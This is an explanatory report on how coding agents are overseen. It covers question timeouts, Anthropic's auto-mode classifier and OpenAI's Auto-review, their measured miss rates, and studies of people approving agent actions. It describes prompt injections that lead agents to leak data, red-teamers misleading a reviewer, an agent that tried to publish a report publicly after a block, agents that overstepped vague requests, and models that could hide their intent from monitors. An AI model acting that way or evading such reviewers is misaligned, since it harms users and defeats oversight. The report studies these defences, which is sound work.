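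Version 2.1.200 made question dialogs wait for an answer by default again and let users opt in to a timeout. Anthropic listed this change first in its release notes. The choices are 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or never (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a shared project can't impose a timer on everyone who works on it.

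The optional timer also treats silence differently from the original one. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), it takes whichever option the user has selected when it expires, even if the agent has marked another as "Recommended". The timer can therefore submit an option that the user highlighted while reading but hadn't decided on before leaving to check something, although using the selected option seems closer to the user's wishes than a guess by the model.

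Thariq, the Claude Code engineer who made the change, explained in an online discussion that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that internal feedback on the timer had been good. Thariq apologised for the rollout and wrote that the timer should have been optional and in the change log from the start. Thariq had not meant the question tool to be a safety gate, but recognised that some users had come to rely on it as one.

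Thariq was trying to solve a real problem. One user replied that they had left an agent running on what they hoped would be an hours-long project, and came back to find that it had asked a question early on and stopped. But the first version was a poor test of the veto window, because people can't object before a deadline they don't know about.

OpenAI's agent Codex also has timed questions. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide the software vendor Aident published under a pen name, describes an optional field in the agent's questions to users that states a time interval. If the field is present, the program displaying the question may resolve it after that interval, and users have seen this happen after 60 seconds. A request for a setting to turn this off was still open on 31 July 2026.

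The model can fill in that field, so it can both ask a question and decide that the question will be settled if no one replies. This weakens the separation between proposing and approving. Mercer suggests instructing the model to leave the field out, but users disagree about whether this works. The guide's more dependable remedy is a small program that removes the field from the request before the question appears on screen.

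### How silence became a "skip" in Cursor

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, questions also expired, but at least part of the cause was a bug. DevinBaillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, described a question that expired after about 44 seconds during an overnight session. The user then left eight test questions unanswered, and all of them expired, after between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes. Each time, the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have".

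The agent receives this same text when a user deliberately presses "skip", so it could not tell a sleeping user from one who was happy to let it use its judgment. In at least one case the message went out while the user was typing an answer, and the agent never received that answer.

Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to dropped connections. When the link between the editor and the company's servers had been idle for too long, it closed, and the editor submitted an empty answer to the open question. The software treated that answer as a skip, so the system went ahead without the user's decision, even though nobody had designed a veto window.

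The complaints continued for months. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, staff told a user with a June build that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user ran three tests, one with a half-typed answer and another with an option selected but not confirmed, and all three questions still expired. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, others asked for a timeout they could turn off and a separate message when time ran out.

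Approvals may have been affected too. In reply to *Questionnaire timeout falsely treated as “skipped”; multi-chat rollback affects other chats*, Cursor staff said the agent could sometimes proceed after "a prompt or approval" timed out, and called this a known issue. Another user saw the agent continue after an unanswered prompt to switch to planning mode. If the staff member's wording was precise, Cursor's bug was more serious than Claude Code's timer, which did not apply to permission prompts.

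Cursor's staff later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, and the question stays open if the connection drops. The build in the June complaint was older, which may be why that user could still reproduce the problem. Cursor did not add a separate message for timeouts because, it said, a skip could no longer happen without the user. I am wary of relying on that alone, since any other fault that produces an empty answer could bring the problem back.

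### The controllers' double bind

Even a well-announced window depends on somebody objecting in time, and the air traffic study by Dekker and Woods suggests that this can be hard. They showed four controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot a picture of a future radar screen on which two streams of traffic crossed. One aircraft then signalled that its radio had failed. The aircraft had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had failed too, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

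The group considered several interventions. One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart, but others called this a "mad scramble" and thought the spacing might be twice what was needed. If every aircraft announced its moves in advance, a busy controller would have too many messages to handle. Taking over only the leading aircraft might push them into conflict with the ones behind. A general warning would help little because nobody could predict what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and the group never reached a consensus.

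Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and has to restrict many aircraft, because it isn't yet clear which are in danger. Waiting gives the controller more information, but leaves little time and a worse situation to take over. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the problem, since somebody has to set its threshold, and it will usually go off too early or too late.

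The study was small and used static pictures of a hypothetical system, so it can't show how often real controllers would fail. But the participants' failure to agree is more telling because they had no hard time limit, whereas working controllers would have had to decide while the aircraft kept moving.

Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where the machinery was already running. Supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing and didn't know how their actions would interfere with its corrections. They often left faults to escalate.

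The double bind applies only partly to the unused storage volume. The owner gets a notice about one named action before it starts, and stopping it has very little downside. They can object on a vague suspicion and look into it later. Doing the same would have had a greater downside for the controllers.

It applies much better to an agent that is halfway through moving a live database and gives five minutes' notice that it will switch off the old server. If the owner objects, customers' new orders may be split between two servers. If the owner lets it continue, any records the agent failed to copy may become unavailable. To choose sensibly, the owner has to work out what the agent has already done, and the five minutes may run out first.

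Dekker and Woods recommend that automation report growing difficulty so the supervisor can ask questions before having to take over. The database agent could tell the owner as soon as its record counts stopped matching, while both servers were still running and a pause would do little harm.

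## The case for asking people less and letting rules and automated reviewers decide

Approval gates and veto windows both rely on someone reading the agent's messages. When there are too many messages, people turn them off, and then nobody checks even the dangerous commands. Advocates of letting standing rules and automated reviewers decide most cases therefore compare the automated reviewer with a user who has told the agent to stop asking, because they think users who read every command carefully are too rare to design for.

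### How users stop the questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that March, put the figure at 93%. Users accept only 61% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic suggests that many people click through the prompts by reflex, but an attentive user could produce the same two figures. Most single commands are routine and should be approved, while a plan can be wrong for reasons unrelated to danger, such as relying on a code library the user dislikes.

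The settings people choose are stronger evidence for asking them less. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some of these may run in a container where the agent can't reach anything valuable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

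Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" allows any program written in Python, including one that deletes the storage volume. Anthropic reports that 43% have rules like this and another 5% allow every shell command, but it is unclear from its wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python". They also argue that approval prompts create risk, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no sandbox. Requiring approval for every action can therefore provide less protection than requiring it rarely.

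### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, which it launched in March 2026 as a research preview for companies on its Team plan. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, takes the user's place for most approvals. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code checks the standing rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as the one for "python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
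2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further review. The user can inspect the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage is a fast filter that answers only yes or no to blocking, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
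4. If the fast filter flags the action, the classifier reviews the same input again, this time reasoning through the case before it answers. The second answer is final.

Suppose the storage agent runs in auto mode, its owner has asked it to "clear out the waste", and its command to delete the volume reaches the classifier. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks the deletion of a stored resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name. It would probably block this command, because the owner's request was too vague to cover the volume.

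The classifier thus checks what the user has already written for consent, instead of asking again as an approval gate would. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to someone else.

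A user can lift many blocks by replying in the conversation, but the reply has to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough to allow a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch of code. The user must also name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one action. No request can lift Anthropic's "hard" blocks while auto mode is on, and by default these cover sending private data to outsiders.

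A user can also prohibit an action in the conversation, but this is less reliable. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier rereads the ban from the transcript each time, so the ban can be lost when the software compacts the conversation. Summer Yue believed her instruction disappeared this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

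### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and most of the tool output.

It withholds the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent about to delete the volume might write that the owner has implicitly approved the deletion, or that the volume is definitely the agent's own. Even an honest agent that has misread the situation could pass its mistake on to the classifier.

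Tool results pose a different danger, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. If the classifier never receives that content, the planted instructions can't influence it directly. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. When given only the tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see the request.

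The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from, such as whether the storage agent found the identifier of the volume it wants to delete in a search for unused volumes or made it up. For some commands, Claude Code now checks a relevant fact itself and passes the result to the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, it checks whether there are any. A similar check on whether a volume is attached to a server would help the storage agent's owner.

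### How the two stages trade errors

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
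| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage has flagged, so it can release an action but cannot block a new one. This reduces false alarms, but it cannot reduce misses and may increase them. Of the 850 ordinary actions that the first stage flagged, the second released about 810. Dividing the rates in the table shows that it upheld about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the correct flags.

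If Anthropic had used only the filter, it would have missed fewer dangerous actions but stopped about one ordinary action in 12. Users who bypass permission prompts would presumably bypass the filter too.

The 17% figure is more important but less certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

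In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

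An automated reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still stop more of them than an approval gate that many users have switched off. If a quarter of sessions run without checks, and dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, a quarter of those actions go through even when the remaining users catch all the rest. The automated reviewer would let through 17% if every session used it.

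That calculation is the best argument for auto mode, but it depends on the bypassed sessions having something valuable to damage, and 25% lies within the uncertainty around 17%. It also applies to users as a whole, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### What happens after a block

An agent with an automated reviewer seldom waits for a person, so auto mode has no timeout in the usual sense. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer way without working around the block. In one session inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

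After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. The first threshold is low because three blocks in a row usually mean that the classifier lacks some information about the user's systems or that the agent keeps trying to get something it shouldn't have. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, each independently, it would block three in a row by chance about once in 16 million sequences.

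The second possibility shows the risk of letting a blocked agent continue. If it tried the same dangerous deletion in three different forms, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. Real attempts would be less independent, because a classifier that detects the danger once will often detect it again, but each new attempt is still another chance for the classifier to miss it.

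Some agents run from a script and cannot ask anyone for approval. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a milder rule, in which the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. Under that rule, the storage agent could leave the volume alone and finish the rest of its job.

The classifier can also fail to return a decision, for example when its server times out. Claude Code then fails closed by denying the action.

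### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI added a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. Codex requests approval when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, for example to use the network. With Auto-review on, a second agent reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing only the reviewer, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

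The two companies disagree about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer gets relevant tool results and the messages that Codex shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. For example, it could look up whether the storage volume is attached to a server, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But text that an attacker planted in a tool result may reach OpenAI's reviewer, and red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled it into approving commands.

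In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI attributes the extra misses mainly to cases too minor to block. That may be right, but the storage agent's owner would worry about deletions in particular.

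According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for human input about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the automated reviewer denied seven actions. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer times out, Codex sends the agent a message saying that the timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

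A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the approval into account, but can still refuse if company policy forbids users to override that kind of denial. Unlike in an ordinary conditional override, the user's decision is not always final.

Auto-review doesn't cover anything the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it doesn't defend against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could make its request look harmless.

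### From an option to the default

In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advised people to keep using it in isolated environments. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default from 14 August, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch that day. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some got a prompt inviting them to change.

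Large companies and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers had more time to decide, but auto mode later became their default too. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this in a check of version 2.1.322 on 12 November. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would adopt the default the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

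By contrast, scripted runs have started in Manual mode by default since version 2.1.302, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval if the builder has provided no way to give it. The storage agent therefore gets an automated reviewer by default when someone starts it at the keyboard, but when it runs on a 2 a.m. schedule, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and doesn't receive it.

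OpenAI has been more cautious with its default. According to its May 2026 documentation, approval prompts go to the user unless somebody selects Auto-review. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a blog post from 7 August, describes a new command-line flag that turns on the reviewer without editing the configuration file. The flag makes Auto-review easier to choose but doesn't make it the default.

### How far to trust the reviewer

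Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer approval prompts. It sells models for long unattended jobs, and it reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It also ran or commissioned the comparisons that favour auto mode, including an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but some of them are weaker evidence than they appear.

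One comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the harm ratings came from a model. Because every session had been flagged, the percentages are also weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

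In another test, Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the agents themselves, since without a reviewer the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

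A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative about the classifier because Apollo looked for attacks that got through. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that succeeded. On a separate set that Anthropic had not received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

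A second worry is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that could serve as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement on wrong answers was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, so better models won't necessarily be more independent reviewers.

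Neither finding comes from models reviewing tool calls, and withholding the agent's explanations removes one way for a mistake to spread. The 17% miss rate already reflects some of this problem, because the 52 actions were real mistakes by Claude and the reviewer was also Claude. Synthetic attacks are a weaker test of shared mistakes because the agent didn't come up with them.

Wang and colleagues regard using one model to guard another as circular, because an attack that manipulates the first may also manipulate its guard. They also cite industry practice, reporting that none of the 21 products they examined used a model to check actions against the user's intent as of April 2026. That count is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which does exactly this and had launched as a preview in March. The argument from practice became weaker still once auto mode was the default.

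Their other objection is that some decisions depend on facts missing from the user's request, such as the finance team's yearly use of the storage volume. A more capable reviewer still won't have those facts. Blocking whatever the user hasn't named is a sensible response, but the volume is safe only if the classifier applies the rule correctly and the owner doesn't approve its deletion, unaware that the finance team uses it.

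Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Auto mode allows this, because an ask rule always prompts a person, whatever the classifier would have decided. The storage agent's owner could write an ask rule for deleting volumes and leave everything else to the classifier. But the rule has to match the command as the agent writes it. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words. A builder who wants a more reliable check can add a small program that inspects the whole command before it runs.

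## Do people notice what they are approving?

An ask rule for deleting volumes leaves the decision to the owner, which helps only if the owner can tell a bad deletion from a harmless one. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement in airline pilots, software testers and members of the public. In the three experiments that involved AI agents, the share of bad requests that people refused ranged from 14% to 76%. Much of that variation seems to come from what was on the screen and what else people were doing.

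### One dangerous command in a long session

The lowest figure comes from a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

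The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

By these counts, the testers would also have added little to the reviewer. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the share caught would have risen from 89% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only six of the 116 that it let through (about 5%), where a second check would have been most useful.

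The results also show approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, so the lower figure may be closer to the refusal rate in everyday work.

Fatigue may not explain all of that fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers, not the same people when fresh and when tired. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also get through more of them, which would put more careless testers in the late group. Fatigue also can't explain why people who had seen few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands.

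The testers probably did worse than a careful owner would have. The code wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose from a deletion and little idea which files mattered. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%, though, because the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

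Anthropic also published the result to justify a new default in a product it sells. Even considerable bias in the design wouldn't erase a gap of 75 percentage points, so I accept that the reviewer did better than these testers. But I wouldn't use 13.6% to estimate how often the storage volume's owner would spot a bad deletion.

The company's comparison of flagged sessions from real use avoids the artificial setting. The company found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm was rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level tested.

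Besides users choosing their own mode, the way sessions were flagged could distort the comparison. If the safety systems also flag sessions in which auto mode blocks a dangerous attempt, the flagged auto mode sessions would include many in which no harm occurred. For example, if each mode had 24 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode.

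The 6.3% is also an imperfect measure of what people overlooked, because users' allow rules may have let some harmful commands in the manual sessions run without a prompt.

### When the machine does more than expected

Even people who are paying attention can miss a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation needed the pilots' consent to its proposed goals and actions, and each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation.

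Some of the conflicts in Olson and Sarter (1999), *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, were in the clearance itself, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In others, the clearance was fine, but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot didn't expect. Pilots were worse at detecting this second kind, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

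Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an example from the 757's flight management computer, which stores the planned route. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, on the assumption that a new approach will need new ones. But if the new runway is an adjacent parallel one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Pilots mostly check that the automation has done what they expect, so they often don't notice the deletion.

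The storage agent's owner could miss a consequence in the same way if deleting a volume also deleted its backups. They would think about whether they still needed the volume, but might never ask what else would be deleted.

In what appears to be the same experiment, Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, and attributes this to a cluttered display full of similar-looking numbers.

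When a system automated the step before approval by loading clearances into the cockpit computers, pilots were also less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an impossible "descent". When the aircraft then climbed unexpectedly, they reacted late or in the wrong way, and some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot they presumed was faulty. An owner who has left an agent to examine hundreds of volumes is in a similar position. They are asked to judge one item from the account while knowing less about what is in it than if they had looked through it themselves.

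Experience and distrust did not always help pilots notice problems. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. An earlier account of the research, Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Warning people to distrust an agent may therefore not make them better at checking it.

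The experiment had only thirty pilots, and because every descent contained a conflict, it can't show how often crews miss such errors in ordinary flight. A flight computer's pages of numbers are also very different from a one-line request on a phone. But the participants were professionals who knew the type of aircraft, so it's hard to attribute their misses to a lack of skill or interest.

### Reading the request and approving it anyway

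A person can also understand a request and still approve something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 members of the public from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

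Yan compared three arrangements:

- 34 participants approved or refused every action.
- 44 participants had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them.
- 35 participants first wrote their own standing rules. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

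Participants asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those using the automated reviewer and 39.6% for those using rules they wrote themselves. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between the rules and the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

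The rules did poorly mainly because most of them left the decision until the AI was about to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without hindering the task. Participants couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try, so keeping the decision open was reasonable, but it also meant they had set no limit. Yan suggests that the screen should show people examples of the requests an "ask" rule will send them, with an estimate of how often they will arrive.

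Rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among participants who were asked about every action. Selection explains part of the gap, because somebody who had chosen "never" for a category got no requests in it. But the rule writers' approval rate is still 54% if every action that didn't reach them is counted as a refusal. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, though the experiment can't test that explanation.

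Asking fewer questions didn't make people stricter, at least over a session of about 11 minutes. The automated reviewer referred 10 of the 18 actions to participants, including all seven that overreached, so none of those seven ran without a person's approval. The instructions said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which made each question a mild warning. Participants spent about 12 seconds per question, compared with 8 in the group that was asked about every action, but still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions.

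Some of these approvals weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. Nearly everybody let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach in the group asked to approve every action falls from 40% to 32%.

Other approvals are harder to excuse because they contradicted what participants had said a few minutes before. Before the simulated day began, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in situations like the ones ahead. The rule writers later received 56 requests for overreaching actions to which they had answered "never", and approved 24 of them. The concrete offer may have changed their minds, or they may have forgotten their earlier answer.

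Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. So a company can't judge its approval gate by asking users whether they feel in control.

Participants did not stand to lose any money or records. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had finished, but an analysis of only the original participants gave a similar result. In that analysis, the rules blocked 25 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The four categories were broad, and people might have chosen "ask" less often if they could have written narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a named person.

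### What more evidence does

Sometimes a person cannot judge a request correctly because it leaves out what makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions an attacker hid in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

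Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions. The screens offered increasing amounts of help. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do.

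| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

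In the invoice case, the fourth screen would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent proposes to send it to the auditor. The user's own restriction would appear at the top in its original wording. The screen wouldn't label the proposal a violation, so the user would have to compare it with the restriction.

People with the fuller screens also refused more legitimate requests, so part of the improvement could be because they were more willing to refuse any request. Signal detection theory can separate this effect from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. It assumes that each request gives a person some impression of danger, and that they refuse when the impression passes a threshold. People with a lower threshold refuse more requests of both kinds.

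By a rough calculation that pools all the participants, well over half of the improvement with the ledger came from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. People with the short description refused 8.3% of legitimate requests and caught 45% of unsafe ones, while the ledger's users refused 14.2% and caught 76%. If people with the short description had lowered their threshold for refusal until they also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones under the standard version of the model.

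Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and it is uncertain whether assembling them in the ledger helped further. After adjustment, ledger users approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the plain log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Ledger users also took about five seconds less per decision, a somewhat firmer result. The ledger made no difference when spotting the danger required connecting several steps; each group approved seven of 30 unsafe requests of this kind. The experiment had only 20 people per screen and no plan registered in advance, so it is more useful for suggesting designs than for measuring how well they work.

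Compared with the short description, the ledger doubled the median decision time, and its users rated the work considerably more demanding. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which makes the ledger's benefit look large relative to the extra effort. Suppose instead that 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that the measured rates still apply. For every 1,000 requests, the ledger would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but people would also refuse nearly 60 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours. The rates would surely change, because people who seldom see an unsafe request have less reason to refuse. Still, a screen like this makes sense for a few serious actions, such as deleting a volume, and not for every command.

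### Can software supply the evidence?

The volunteers always saw a correct statement of the consequence. A real system has to work out the consequence itself, so Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind the ledger. It records what the agent's tools do, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the software marks the file as derived from everything the agent read to make it. Before a consequential action, the software checks the combined effect against the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

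The monitor flagged 107 of 120 scripted cases that broke the user's instruction, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 matching harmless cases. It flagged 95% of violations that were visible in the action itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of which files came from which, the 86% fell to 60%.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anybody. Hossain and colleagues tested two small open models against 120 attacks each. Blocking cut the number of successful attacks from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. The number of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. The attacks were variations on only 24 templates, so they were less varied than 120 separately written attacks would be.

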